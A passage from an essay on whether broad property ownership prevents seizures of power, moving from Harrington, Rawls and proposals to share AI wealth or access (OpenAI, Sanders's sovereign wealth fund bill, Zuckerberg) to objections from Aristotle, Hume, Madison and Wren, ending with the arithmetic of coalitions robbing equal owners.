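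Webster limits how long a family can be sure of keeping its property but, unlike Harrington, does not limit how much one person can own. Free sale can concentrate land as well as disperse it, because a rich man may buy out his neighbours. Webster expects hard-working and thrifty people to keep getting their share, and he thinks commercial fortunes rise and fall too quickly to threaten the government. His view of commercial fortunes may have been reasonable for the trading houses of his day, but it is less convincing for a modern company, which can outlive its founders and never has to divide itself among heirs. Inheritance also takes generations to break up a great fortune, while its owner needs only a few years to use it against the state.

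### Property-owning democracy

In the twentieth century, James Meade and John Rawls applied the idea to capital in general. *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (O'Neill, 2009) sets out their proposals. Meade wanted the state to tax inheritance and large gifts heavily, spread that capital among citizens, and spend more on their education. Rawls adopted Meade's general plan and his name for it, "property-owning democracy". He objected that the ordinary welfare state can pay generous benefits and still leave most productive assets with a small group, which then controls the economy and much of political life.

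O'Neill imagines a society in which a small elite makes every decision about investment and production. Even if the government taxed the elite and redistributed the money until everyone had the same income, the elite would still decide which jobs existed and how people worked. Redistributing income afterwards doesn't take away that power, so Rawls wants to spread capital before people start earning from it. Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving every young adult $80,000 from inheritance taxes, but a single grant may not be enough. O'Neill points out that capital could still become concentrated again within each generation.

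Rawls wants to disperse capital in this way to weaken the means of domination. He worries that a rich minority will use its influence over the state to write property laws that keep it rich. This resembles the gradual dismantling of checks much more than a military coup, and it may not break any rule. Rawls also doesn't trust dispersed capital to protect politics by itself, so he adds public funding of political parties, limits on private money in campaigns, and public forums for debate.

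The overall aim is a just society, and protection from a dominant few is only part of it. In O'Neill's reading, the rules on political money protect citizens' equal political liberty, while the wide dispersal of capital and the inheritance taxes mainly serve fair opportunity and Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off. O'Neill also stresses self-respect, because people with a say over productive resources are more likely to feel like equals than people who live on transfers, who may come to feel like passive beneficiaries. One could accept all of this and still doubt that dispersed capital would stop a determined president or general from seizing power.

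### Income from AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested several ways to share the wealth that AI creates. One of his older proposals, quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, was to tax large companies each year at 2.5 per cent of their market value, payable in shares to a public fund. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own roughly a fifth of each company after ten years.

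In a podcast interview in May 2024, Altman floated a different idea that he called "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model and could use it, sell it or give it away. This would distribute the use of computing power and any income from it, but holders would have no say over the data centre or what the company did with the remaining capacity. Altman presented the idea as a possible replacement for universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, so he was concerned with fair shares rather than seizures of power. The right to sell would also let a rich buyer collect other people's slices, which is the kind of accumulation Harrington limited land purchases to prevent.

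By 2026 OpenAI had turned to proposing a stake that citizens would hold together. In April it published policy ideas that *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as "early and exploratory", and by June it had received more than 400 responses. One idea is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. According to the passages Gardels quotes, the fund could invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt the technology, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and companies to work out where the initial money would come from.

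The fund distributes income. OpenAI describes it as a way for people to share in growth whatever their starting wealth. It does not present the fund as a defence against factions or propose that citizens vote the shares. Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, supports the plan for a similar reason: the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of equities, so most people would gain little from a boom in AI stocks. He also warns readers to suspect a technology company's proposals of serving its own interests.

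A regular payment might still give people less reason to support an upheaval, because their income would be secure. But Harrington's premise was that whoever feeds a people rules them. If machines replaced most paid work and households lived on money from a public fund, those households would depend on whoever could stop the payments, unlike a farmer who grows his own food.

OpenAI treats concentrated control as a separate problem and proposes to address it through broad access to AI. The Decoder reports that, in its paper, OpenAI puts this access on a par with literacy or electricity as a basis for taking part in the economy. In the passages from Gardels, OpenAI argues that people everywhere must be able to use AI in ways that give them real influence at work, in markets and in democratic politics. But it also expects that some systems may need tight control for safety, and it says broad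 participation should not depend on access to the most powerful models. Most citizens would then have a useful model and perhaps a dividend, while a smaller group kept the strongest systems.

### Votes in AI companies

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to hold votes as well as income. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as S.4825, in the Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

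Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, gives two reasons for the plan. The first is that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission, so the public deserves a share of the wealth. This is a claim about fairness and would hold even if the companies had no political power. The second is that a handful of billionaires should not determine the future of the technology with virtually no democratic input. This reason is closer to the republican argument because it aims to limit what a few people can do, although Sanders does not present the bill as a safeguard against coups.

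The bill would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, large models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The rule covers every class of share, including those with extra votes, so a founder whose special shares carried 60 per cent of the votes would end up with 30 per cent. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work, so that the public would have a stake only in the AI business.

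A fund would hold the shares and could pay out 5 per cent of its average value each year. Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's starting value at $7 trillion and the possible payment at more than $1,000 a person. With about 340 million people in the country, that works out as:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,030

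Congress would decide how much went out in cash and how much paid for things such as health care, education and housing.

The bill gives "all voting and governance rights" in the shares to a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, rather than to citizens. The commission would be a seven-member body within the Treasury Department. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's lists. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not hold shares in the AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter.

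The commission would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needed a majority but could not force one through alone. Sanders's office similarly describes the commission's role as blocking decisions that hurt the public and pushing for ones that help.

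A veto of this kind would weaken a founder who wanted to use an AI company against the state. It would do much less against people who already run the state, because one federal body would hold half the votes in every large American AI company. A similar fear led the citizens of Oceana to forbid their treasury to buy more land. Sanders's limits on removing commissioners and on their party membership are meant to keep the commission independent, but one party could still hold a majority of four of the seven seats.

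The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, raises the related objection that suppliers would compete for the White House's favour instead of offering better products. It also doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating rival companies, since the public's directors would have the same goals at each company. IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a Congressional Research Service report that warns of possible constitutional challenges to the plan.

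### Access to AI

Some leaders of AI companies use language that Harrington would have recognised, but they propose to spread the use of AI without spreading its ownership. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write for OpenAI that the future will be safer if power is broadly distributed, and that concentrated power "creates fragility". They don't want a few companies, governments or individuals to hold most of the power. Their main remedy is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.

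They compare this to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison works for living standards, but an ordinary electricity customer gets electricity and no say in how the utility is run. Many rural Americans did get a say, because the lines that reached them from the 1930s onwards belonged to cooperatives whose customers were members. Altman and Pachocki call for public oversight, and for an international organisation that could help slow AI development when necessary. They do not propose that users own or govern the systems they rely on.

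Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, makes the most detailed argument of this kind in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, within a few years, and he relies on a balance of power to keep it safe. He argues that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer, whereas a person who had the only one would have an unfair advantage even when in the wrong. Likewise, a single owner of the best AI could break into almost any computer system, but universal access would let everyone fix their own.

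Zuckerberg proposes distributing access to personal AI agents. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, auction additional compute, and release some models openly. Nobody would receive shares or votes in Meta. The plan is supposed to limit the means of seizing power, because no group would have sole access to the technology, and to strengthen resistance, because ordinary people could use it to hold their own against companies and governments. Critics of open release worry that it would also strengthen people who want to do harm.

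Access to the same model does not give people equal power. An auction lets those with more money run more copies for longer, and Zuckerberg says that defenders with more compute can get much more intelligence out of the same models. He welcomes this when the defenders are the police and the army, who he thinks must always have more power and resources than criminals. But in a self-coup, the threat comes from the people who command the police and the army.

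Zuckerberg does discuss government tyranny. He wants as few restrictions as possible on what individuals can use, and a private mode that even Meta cannot read. He also wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models during training, and perhaps a period in which only the government has the advantage. Early government access may well help secure power grids and hospitals, but it would also put the state ahead of its citizens in the technology that is supposed to let them check state power.

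Zuckerberg raises another difficulty that ordinary access cannot solve. An AI system that improves its own design might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. A system with a small fraction of the world's compute could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other AI developers and cloud companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the large majority of it to individual people's goals. The balance of power would then depend on those companies keeping their word.

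Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, also acknowledges that he controls the company. He says that nobody should decide alone how superintelligence reaches the public, and Meta is giving its board the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to check each release against them. That limits what Meta can release, but users still cannot stop the company from raising prices or cutting them off. Openly released models are a partial exception, because Meta could not take back copies that users had already downloaded, although users would still need chips to run them.

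Aristotle and Tocqueville expected people with moderate property to want less from politics. Zuckerberg does not expect this. He regards competing interests as natural and relies on them to check one another, so the balance lasts only as long as the strongest of them have no reason to combine.

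## The case that faction has other roots

Zuckerberg's hope that rival interests will check one another has a long history. James Madison built a theory of government on it in 1787, because he thought no distribution of property could stop people from forming factions. Aristotle and the Scottish philosopher David Hume had already given reasons for doubting that equal holdings would prevent them. All three thought property mattered a good deal, but they expected a country where everyone owned some to have much more trouble than Harrington did.

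### Aristotle on Phaleas

According to Aristotle's *Politics*, Phaleas of Chalcedon was the first to propose that citizens should have equal possessions. He thought a new colony could start with equal holdings, and an established city could reach equality through marriage if the rich only gave dowries and the poor only received them. Some Greeks held that all revolutions were about property, so equalising it seemed to remove their cause.

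Aristotle replies that people's desires need equalising more than their possessions do. Some men steal because they are hungry, and a modest property and steady work would stop them. But he says men who want far more than they need commit the worst crimes, since nobody becomes a tyrant to escape the cold. Phaleas also wanted equal education, but Aristotle points out that giving everyone the same schooling doesn't help if it makes them all greedy or ambitious.

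He adds that the common people quarrel over unequal property, while the upper class quarrels over equal honours, because its members think they deserve more than an equal share. Equality could therefore create a grievance among the people best placed to act on it. Harrington's rotation in office is a partial answer, but a man who thinks himself better than his neighbours may not be satisfied with three years in the Senate followed by three years out.

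This is a strong objection to the claim that broad ownership removes the motive for seizing power, since one ambitious man is enough to make the attempt. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about means, because a would-be tyrant who isn't poor still needs followers, and poor people are easier to recruit. Aristotle accepts some of this. He calls poverty the parent of revolution and crime, says that equal property does a little to prevent quarrels, and elsewhere wants a large middle class.

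Aristotle's own remedy is to train the better sort of people not to want more and to stop the rest from getting more. He doesn't explain what would restrain the desires of whoever does the training and stopping.

### Hume on opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asks how a few people can govern everyone else when the governed are always stronger. He concludes that rulers depend on opinion, meaning what people believe about the government's usefulness and its right to rule. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

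Hume distinguishes the belief that a government is useful from the belief that particular people have a right to rule, which usually comes from their having ruled for a long time. He adds a belief in the right to property. He thinks rewards and fear matter too, but only once somebody has authority. A man who promises jobs must look likely to have jobs to give, and a tyrant whom nobody obeyed could hurt only the people within his reach.

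Harrington argued that soldiers follow whoever feeds them. If Hume is right, soldiers must also believe that their paymaster is entitled to command, and a landlord can collect rent only because people accept that he owns the land. Hume's view also weakens Harrington's claim that an army cannot live for long on taxes, because people who think a tax is lawful may keep paying it for generations, even if they dislike it.

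Hume argues that a government can last "for several ages" while one group holds the power and another holds most of the property. He thinks this happens mainly when a group has grown rich but the constitution gives it no share in government. Its members then have no accepted ground for claiming authority, and a public attached to the old order won't support them. If the constitution gives them even a small share, they can gradually expand it until their power matches their wealth, as the House of Commons did.

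This is more useful than Harrington's general rule, but Hume doesn't support the main claim well. He names no government that lasted for ages with power and property in different hands. In his one example, power did shift to the property owners after a delay, which Harrington could have accepted.

In *Whether the British Government inclines more to Absolute Monarchy*, Hume argues that the same amount of wealth gives more power when one person holds it than when many people share it. He compares a hundred people who have £1,000 a year each with one person who has £100,000. The hundred spend their income on themselves, and only their servants and tradesmen benefit. The rich man can put many people in his debt, keep many more hoping for favours, and act without persuading ninety-nine others to agree. Hume says that Crassus, a man of no great talent, used his money to hold his own against both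 Pompey and Caesar, and that the Medici became masters of Florence with a fortune that was probably small beside the city's total wealth.

Harrington thought one man or a few needed about three-quarters of the land to rule securely. Hume thought a far smaller share could be dangerous in one person's hands. He estimated that the British crown controlled nearly £3 million a year, a little over a thirtieth of the nation's income, and thought this money was slowly increasing its power. His argument gives defenders of broad ownership a reason to worry about much smaller fortunes than Harrington did. It also means that small owners may be unable to stop a rich man even when together they own nearly everything.

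A large number of owners does not guarantee safety either. Hume notes in *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth* that Poland had more than 10,000 nobles, twice the number Harrington thought would keep a commonwealth safe, and that they oppressed everyone else. The same families always held power, and the other nobles followed a few of them. Hume calls *Oceana* the only valuable model of a commonwealth so far, but he thinks its agrarian law would fail because rich men would register their land under other people's names, as they had in Rome.

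People form factions even when their interests don't conflict. Hume, in *Of Parties in General*, traces some factions to interest and others to principle or to affection for a family or leader. Two Roman tribes voted against each other's candidates for nearly three hundred years over an old quarrel about how to punish a defeated town. The Guelfs and Ghibellines of medieval Italy, who began as supporters of the pope and the emperor, kept fighting long after that difference had disappeared.

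Hume's most striking example is the rivalry between the Greens and the Blues, who supported different teams of charioteers in Constantinople. He says they ruined the empire, which is an exaggeration, since it lasted until 1453. But in 532 the two groups joined in a riot, proclaimed a rival emperor and nearly drove out Justinian, who survived because his generals' troops slaughtered the crowd. The riot was also largely about taxes and hated ministers, but the racing clubs gave angry people a ready-made organisation that they could join without owning land.

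### The Restoration as a test

Hume's favourite evidence against Harrington is the return of the monarchy in 1660. He says Harrington was so sure of his principle that he declared it impossible to restore monarchy in England, but "his book was scarcely published when the king was restored".

In *Oceana*, Harrington argues that equal estates bring equal power, and that "where there is equality of power, there can be no monarchy". A new king would therefore have to redistribute the land first.

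But early in 1660, General George Monck marched his army from Scotland to London and brought back the members of Parliament whom soldiers had expelled in 1648. The country then elected a new Parliament, the Convention, which called Charles II home in May. Morrill (1988), in *The Later Stuarts*, quotes the Convention's declaration that Charles's title had been complete since his father's death, without any proclamation. The Convention treated him as already king by inheritance, which is what Hume means by a belief in someone's right to rule.

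Malcolm (1999) writes in *Malcolm on the English Revolution Part 2* that the Restoration of Charles II came as a relief to most Englishmen. John Adams, though he admired Harrington's principle, wrote that a "vast body" of gentlemen and common people already wanted the royal family back in the 1650s.

Charles II returned to the throne without anyone first rebuilding the old nobility's estates. According to The Victorian Web, he promised before his return to accept Parliament's decisions about disputed land. Harrington had expected landowners to vote against a king because they would lose their land, but Parliament could restore Charles without that loss.

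The best reply on Harrington's behalf is that Charles's monarchy wasn't the kind he had ruled out. Harrington had also written that a king who takes his laws from a popular council can be no more than "a subordinate magistrate" unless he has force, and Charles had little of his own. British History Online's *Introduction* explains that Charles inherited a large army whose existence threatened his throne, and that it would not disband without its back pay. Parliament voted nearly £1 million to pay it off. The History Learning Site adds that Parliament promised him £1.2 million a year, and that he gave up the crown's old feudal rights and could not tax without Parliament's consent.

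Morrill calls the Restoration "the clear, firm settlement that failed", and its later history gives Harrington some support. James II built a much larger army than his brother's and still lost the throne in 1688, when leading landowners and many of his officers went over to William of Orange. Harrington seems to have expected something like this. When his political club broke up in February 1660, he reportedly said that if the king came back and called a Parliament of the greatest royalists in England, they would all be republicans within seven years, provided they were men of property.

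Charles II had more power than a subordinate magistrate would have had. The royalist Parliament elected in 1661 sat until 1679 and quarrelled with him over money and religion, but it never turned against monarchy. In its first year it confirmed that he alone commanded the militia. He governed without any Parliament for the last four years of his reign, helped by French subsidies and growing customs revenue. Besides, if any king who needs Parliament's money counts as a magistrate, hardly anything that happened in England could have proved Harrington wrong.

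Hume is therefore right that Harrington's specific prediction failed. Harrington's theory fits the following decades better, because landowners kept control of taxation and in 1689 decided who should be king. The distribution of property limited the king's power but did not determine whether England had a king.

The events of 1660 are less decisive as evidence about seizures of power, because an elected Parliament invited Charles back, and Harrington had always admitted that a people could give up its freedom by consent. Monck's role is more worrying for Harrington's theory. With a few thousand disciplined soldiers, this one general decided which politicians could sit in Parliament, despite widespread ownership of land.

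### Madison's tenth *Federalist*

By 1787, several American state legislatures had passed laws that Madison thought unjust to creditors and other minorities, and he wanted to explain how a republic could avoid this. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) says the two ways to deal with faction are to remove its causes or to control its effects.

One way to remove the causes of faction is to abolish liberty, which Madison calls worse than the disease, like getting rid of air because it feeds fire. The other is to give every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. He thinks this is impossible because people reason badly and self-love attaches them to their own conclusions. They also differ in ability, so if the government protects their freedom to use their abilities, some will acquire more property than others. An equal distribution would not last unless the government kept interfering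 with the freedom that Madison thinks it exists to protect.

Madison agrees with Harrington that property is the most common and durable source of faction. But he blames its "various and unequal distribution", which covers differences in the kind of property people own as well as the amount. Suppose a farmer and a moneylender each have £1,000, one in fields and the other in loans. If the farmer has borrowed to buy seed, he gains when paper money loses its value, and the moneylender loses. Landowners and manufacturers likewise disagree about taxes on foreign goods. Equalising the amount people own would not remove these conflicts.

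Madison also lists religion, theories of government and attachment to ambitious leaders among the causes of faction. Where people have nothing serious to fight about, he says, "the most frivolous and fanciful distinctions" have been enough to cause conflict. He thinks some politicians were wrong to suppose that equal political rights would make citizens equal in their possessions and alike in their opinions.

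Since the causes of faction will remain, Madison turns to controlling its effects. He thinks the majority can defeat a minority faction by voting. A majority faction is more dangerous, and can be stopped only if most people don't share the same unjust aim at the same time or can't act on it together.

Madison argues that a large republic makes a majority faction less likely to form and harder to organize. If a town has only farmers and merchants, one group will be the majority and can oppress the other. A country with farmers, merchants, shipbuilders, lenders and a dozen churches may have no majority with a common purpose. Even if one exists, its members live far apart and may not know how many agree with them. Madison adds that people who know their aims are dishonest trust one another less as more of them become involved.

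Madison also thinks a larger republic chooses better representatives, because the number of seats grows more slowly than the population. If one citizen in a hundred is fit for office, a republic with 10,000 citizens and 100 seats has one fit candidate for each seat, while a republic with a million citizens and 500 seats has twenty. But he admits that dishonest men may win elections through intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters.

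Hume had already argued that a large republic would be harder to set up than a small one but less prone to faction afterwards. He also warned that people scattered across a big country find it hard to agree on a free constitution but can easily admire the same man, who may use his popularity to seize power. Madison played down this danger, expecting a factious leader to "kindle a flame" in one state without spreading it to the others. That was reasonable when news travelled by horse and ship, but a modern president can speak to the whole country every day.

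Madison's argument also applies less to seizures of power than it might seem to. He writes that a minority faction can "convulse the society" but cannot carry out its violence under the forms of the constitution. The need for a majority gives some protection against a group that must win votes, including a party that wants to dismantle checks one law at a time, but little against a coup, because plotters don't need a majority. A bigger country has more voters to win over, but taking its capital may not require more officers.

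### Institutions and very unequal property

Madison never said that a large republic made the distribution of property unimportant. His essay lists "an equal division of property" among "improper or wicked" projects, along with paper money and the abolition of debts, but he was objecting to a majority taking what others own. In *Parties*, written five years later while he was opposing Treasury policies that he thought enriched speculators, he recommended laws that would gradually reduce extreme wealth and lift the poorest people into comfort without violating property rights. He also wanted government to avoid giving a few people needless chances to grow richer. His last recommendation was to make parties check one another in conflicts that nothing else could prevent.

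Madison even mocked the idea that more inequality would be useful because it would create more parties to balance. He compared this to promoting new vices to counteract the old ones. Madison and Harrington therefore agree on much of the practical policy, but they differ over what to expect from it, because Madison thought a country with moderate fortunes would still need a full system of representation and divided power.

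It is less clear whether that apparatus can work when property is very unequal, and Florence is a discouraging example. The city filled its highest offices by lot for two-month terms, a much stricter rotation than Harrington's. The Medici kept the lottery but had their allies decide whose names went into the bags. They controlled the city through its own procedures for decades, much as modern leaders dismantle checks without openly abolishing them.

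Two recent works of legal scholarship argue that the American constitution has a similar weakness. In *The Crisis of the Middle-Class Constitution* (2017), Ganesh Sitaraman contrasts it with older systems that were designed for conflict between rich and poor and gave each group its own institution. Roman plebeians had tribunes, and English nobles had the House of Lords. The American constitution has no body reserved for either class. He argues that this is because the founders thought their country was unusually equal and had enough land to stay that way. If he is right, Madison's institutions depend on a relative equality that they do nothing to maintain.

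In *The Anti-Oligarchy Constitution* (2022), Joseph Fishkin and William Forbath make a stronger claim about what the constitution requires. They describe a tradition, from the founding to the New Deal of the 1930s, in which politicians argued that the constitution obliged them to prevent oligarchy and keep a broad middle class open to everyone. Most lawyers later came to treat economic policy as separate from constitutional law. An essay in The Blindspot also treats concentrated wealth as a concern, but it reads the constitution as allowing Congress to regulate commerce without requiring it to protect the middle class's share of prosperity.

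Many founders thought that republics needed widely spread property, as the letters of Adams and the essays of Webster show, but their belief doesn't prove that they were right. The equality they saw was among white men, in a country where nearly one person in five was enslaved in 1790. The United States became extremely unequal in the late nineteenth century without a coup against the national government, although rich men gained great influence over legislatures by legal and illegal means. Institutions seem able to block an open seizure of power for a long time despite such inequality, but they are worse at stopping wealthy people from bending the rules.

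The critics' position would look much weaker if countries with widespread property ownership regularly avoided seizures of power despite bitter religious or ethnic divisions and poor institutions. Statistical studies of inequality and coups bear on part of this question. Hume's theory is harder to test than Madison's because, after a government falls, people can always say it had lost the support of opinion. A fair test would have to measure what soldiers and citizens believed before the fall.

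One American case supports the critics. In November 1898, armed white supremacists in Wilmington, North Carolina, forced out the city's elected government, in which Black and white politicians shared power, and killed many Black residents. Wilmington had a substantial Black middle class, including business owners and professionals. Their property didn't protect them and may have increased their attackers' resentment. Living in the kind of large republic Madison recommended didn't protect them either, since the federal government did not intervene and the men who had seized the city kept control of it.

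## Whether equal owners would rob one another

Aristotle, Hume and Madison all thought that people with equal property would find something else to fight about. In 1657, the royalist writer Matthew Wren suggested that they might fight over the property itself.

Harrington said that his 5,000 owners, each with £2,000 a year, would never break the agrarian law, because "that were to agree to rob one another". The 5,000 can't get richer as a group by robbing one another, but 3,000 of them can get richer by robbing the other 2,000.

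### Wren's objections

Wren's *Considerations on Mr. Harrington's Commonwealth of Oceana* (1657) criticizes Harrington's example of two girls who share a cake by having one cut and the other choose. Wren points out that the girls live under a schoolmistress, who would correct an unfair division. If they had found the cake by chance, with nobody in charge, he argues, the stronger girl would have eaten all of it, or given the other a piece in exchange for fetching water. Dividing and choosing therefore needs a government to enforce it, so it can't explain how a government keeps the peace.

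Wren also calls it "altogether impossible" for a constitution to leave nobody with an interest in sedition, because any country will have an ambitious poor man who hopes to gain from disorder and a vicious rich man who hopes it will protect him. In his view, then, sedition can be prevented only by denying people the means to carry it out. His remedy is a ruler so much stronger than everyone else that nobody would dare to resist, though he says little about what would stop that ruler from taking everything.

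Wren's best objection concerns the agrarian law. Oceana gives votes and arms to 200,000 men, while at most 5,000 can hold land at the £2,000 limit. Wren asks why the 200,000 would not lower the limit to £1,000, and then lower it again. The law wouldn't protect the 5,000, because they would have no better title to their £2,000 than the 300 greatest landowners had to the excess that Harrington wanted to divide. Wren expects the limit to keep falling until the people who would lose from another cut outnumber those who would gain.

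Harrington's figures show where it would stop in the worst case, in which some men hold land right up to the limit and the rest hold none:

£10,000,000 ÷ £100 = 100,000 owners

At a limit of £100 a year, half of the 200,000 men own land. If the limit falls any lower, the owners become a majority and vote against further cuts. Wren meant this as a warning about levelling, but a country where half the armed citizens own land is much closer to broad ownership than one with 5,000 landowners.

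### Harrington's replies

Harrington answered the same year in *The prerogative of popular government*. He compares Wren's objections to throws of the dice and claims to find fifteen false dice in the first throw. His main reply, as in *Oceana*, is that nobody now living has to "part with a farthing". He also points out that Wren had advised kings to cut down nobles who grew too great, yet called it unjust for a commonwealth to do the same.

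The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the main reply doesn't answer the worry that the limit could keep falling. A later assembly could halve the limit, apply the change at the next inheritance, and again say that no living person had lost anything.

Harrington's stronger argument against levelling was that labour brought England three or four times as much as the rent of land, so a people that stopped work to fight over estates would destroy its own living. The whole £10 million in rent, shared among 200,000 men, would give each only £50 a year, which a labourer would have to weigh against his lost wages. This should discourage a long war, but it does less to discourage a short one, because he would lose wages only during the fighting and would collect rent every year afterwards.

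Wren also predicted that a limit on land would push ambitious men into trade, until the capital was a city of princes and the countryside a commonwealth of cottagers. Harrington replied that ambitious men could turn to conquest instead. Once soldiers had won five new provinces, Oceana would have more nobles with £14,000 a year in land than it could otherwise have with £4,000. So Harrington's owners leave one another alone partly because they can rob foreigners, which works only while there are foreigners weak enough to rob. Conquest may also create the sort of man the agrarian law was meant to prevent. Julius Caesar, for example, paid for much of his political influence with plunder from Gaul.

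In *The Art of Law-giving* (1659), Harrington compares a commonwealth to a household of six or ten people with £300 a year each. None of them can claim to be master of the others, so they have to live by rules they all accept. This shows that no single member can dominate the house, but it doesn't rule out six of the ten turning out the other four and having £500 each.

The quarrel got worse. Wren published *Monarchy Asserted* in 1659, and Harrington replied with *Politicaster*, which an old biographical dictionary calls "an indecent piece of buffoonery" in its entry *Wren, Matthew*.

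### Three thousand against two thousand

Suppose that 3,000 of Harrington's 5,000 owners dispossess the other 2,000 and share the land equally:

£10,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ £3,333 each

Every winner is £1,333 a year better off. But the 3,000 are now equal owners too, and 1,800 of them can do the same thing to the other 1,200:

£10,000,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ £5,556 each

A defender of Harrington might say that a sensible owner would see the second robbery coming and refuse to join the first. Whether he would refuse depends on what he knows. If he can't tell which side of the second robbery he will be on, he has a three in five chance of being among the winners:

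(1,800 ÷ 3,000) × £5,556 ≈ £3,333

A second robbery only moves land around among the 3,000, so their average stays at £3,333 a year, still more than the £2,000 each started with. Even if they kept robbing one another until one man owned everything, each would have one chance in 3,000 of getting £10 million a year, which also averages £3,333. Foreseeing later robberies therefore doesn't by itself give an owner a reason to stay out of the first.

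Few people would take that last bet, because they fear ruin. Suppose that four times as much land is worth only twice as much to an owner, since he needs the first few hundred pounds to feed his family and would spend the last few hundred on another coach. If he expects one more robbery after the first, he is indifferent between joining the plot and keeping his £2,000, and if he expects two more, he stays out.

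Owners are better protected when they know who would be robbed next. If everyone can see that the next 1,200 victims will be, say, the northern owners, then those owners would be giving up a safe £2,000 for £3,333 that they would soon lose. They refuse to join, and the remaining 1,800 face 3,200 people instead of 2,000. Plotters therefore have good reason to keep their future victims from knowing who they are. In 43 BC, Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus took control of Rome together, outlawed hundreds of wealthy men and seized their estates. Seven years later Octavian pushed out Lepidus, who presumably had not expected to be next, and five years after that he defeated Antony.

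The 3,000 also gain only if more than £6 million of the £10 million survives the fighting, so a war that ruined 40 per cent of the land's yield would leave them no better off. If they expect a second, equally destructive robbery, a loss of about 23 per cent each time is enough to cancel the gain. So although foresight doesn't deter a plotter when robbery destroys nothing, it otherwise makes him count the losses from later robberies as well as his own.

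Some of those losses arise without any fighting. Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, argues that levelling property would destroy wealth as well as security, because people count on keeping what they have earned or inherited. An owner who expects to lose his fields next year won't drain them now. Harrington's £10 million would shrink with each round of robbery, leaving later plotters to fight over poorer land.

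### How the prize grows as the plot shrinks

The same arithmetic works for a coalition of any size. Suppose *n* owners hold *h* each, and a share *c* of them can take everything. The total is *nh* and there are *cn* winners, so each winner ends up with:

*nh* ÷ *cn* = *h* ÷ *c*

Each winner multiplies his holding by 1/*c*. The table applies this rule to the 5,000 owners. Its last column gives 1 − *c*, the share of the land's yield that fighting would have to destroy to leave the winners no better off.

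| Winners | Share of owners (*c*) | Each then has, per year | Multiple (1/*c*) | Destruction that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60% | £3,333 | 1.67 | 40% |
| 500 | 10% | £20,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 1% | £200,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.2% | £1,000,000 | 500 | 99.8% |

The land yields £10 million whether 5,000 people own it or 300 do, so equal ownership doesn't reduce the amount a faction could seize. The incentive to seize it is stronger when fewer people are needed. A majority of equal owners would risk a war for a gain of two-thirds, and many of them might decide against it. Ten men who could seize the land alone would still gain even if they destroyed most of the country.

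A small group can also accept worse odds of success than a large one. If a plotter who fails loses only his estate, he gains on average by trying whenever the chance of success is greater than *c*. The 3,000 need a chance better than 6 in 10, while the ten need only better than 1 in 500. Failed plotters have usually lost more than their estates, so the real thresholds are higher, but the small group's is still much lower.

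Harrington can reply that a small group has more people to rob. The ten plotters must dispossess 4,990 owners, or 499 each, and each owner yields only £2,000. If 300 lords held all the land, each would yield about £33,333, and if a million smallholders held it, each would yield £10. Suppose the soldiers and bailiffs needed to keep hold of each confiscated estate cost £15 a year. Robbing the lords would then be very profitable and robbing the smallholders would lose money, even though the land yields the same total. This is the best argument that equality deters robbery, and it fits Harrington's remark that confiscation is fruitless where many people have equal shares.

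Broad ownership fails to deter plotters if they can tax owners instead of confiscating their property. People who take over a working state also take over its tax collectors, who already know where everyone lives and what they owe. Ten men who controlled the treasury could leave smallholders on their farms and tax them every year. How small the group can be depends on how many soldiers and officials it needs, and machines that replaced some of them could make it smaller.

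### Dividing the dollar

Game theorists study a simple version of this problem called divide-the-dollar. Three people divide a dollar by majority vote, each wants as much as possible, and anyone can propose a new division at any time.

Say Ann, Bob and Carl begin with equal shares of a dollar. Ann and Bob vote to take 50 cents each and leave Carl with nothing. Carl then offers Bob 60 cents and keeps 40, which leaves them both better off. Ann, who now has nothing, offers Carl 50 cents and takes the other 50. That leaves Bob with nothing, so he starts making offers, and the three can go on like this forever.

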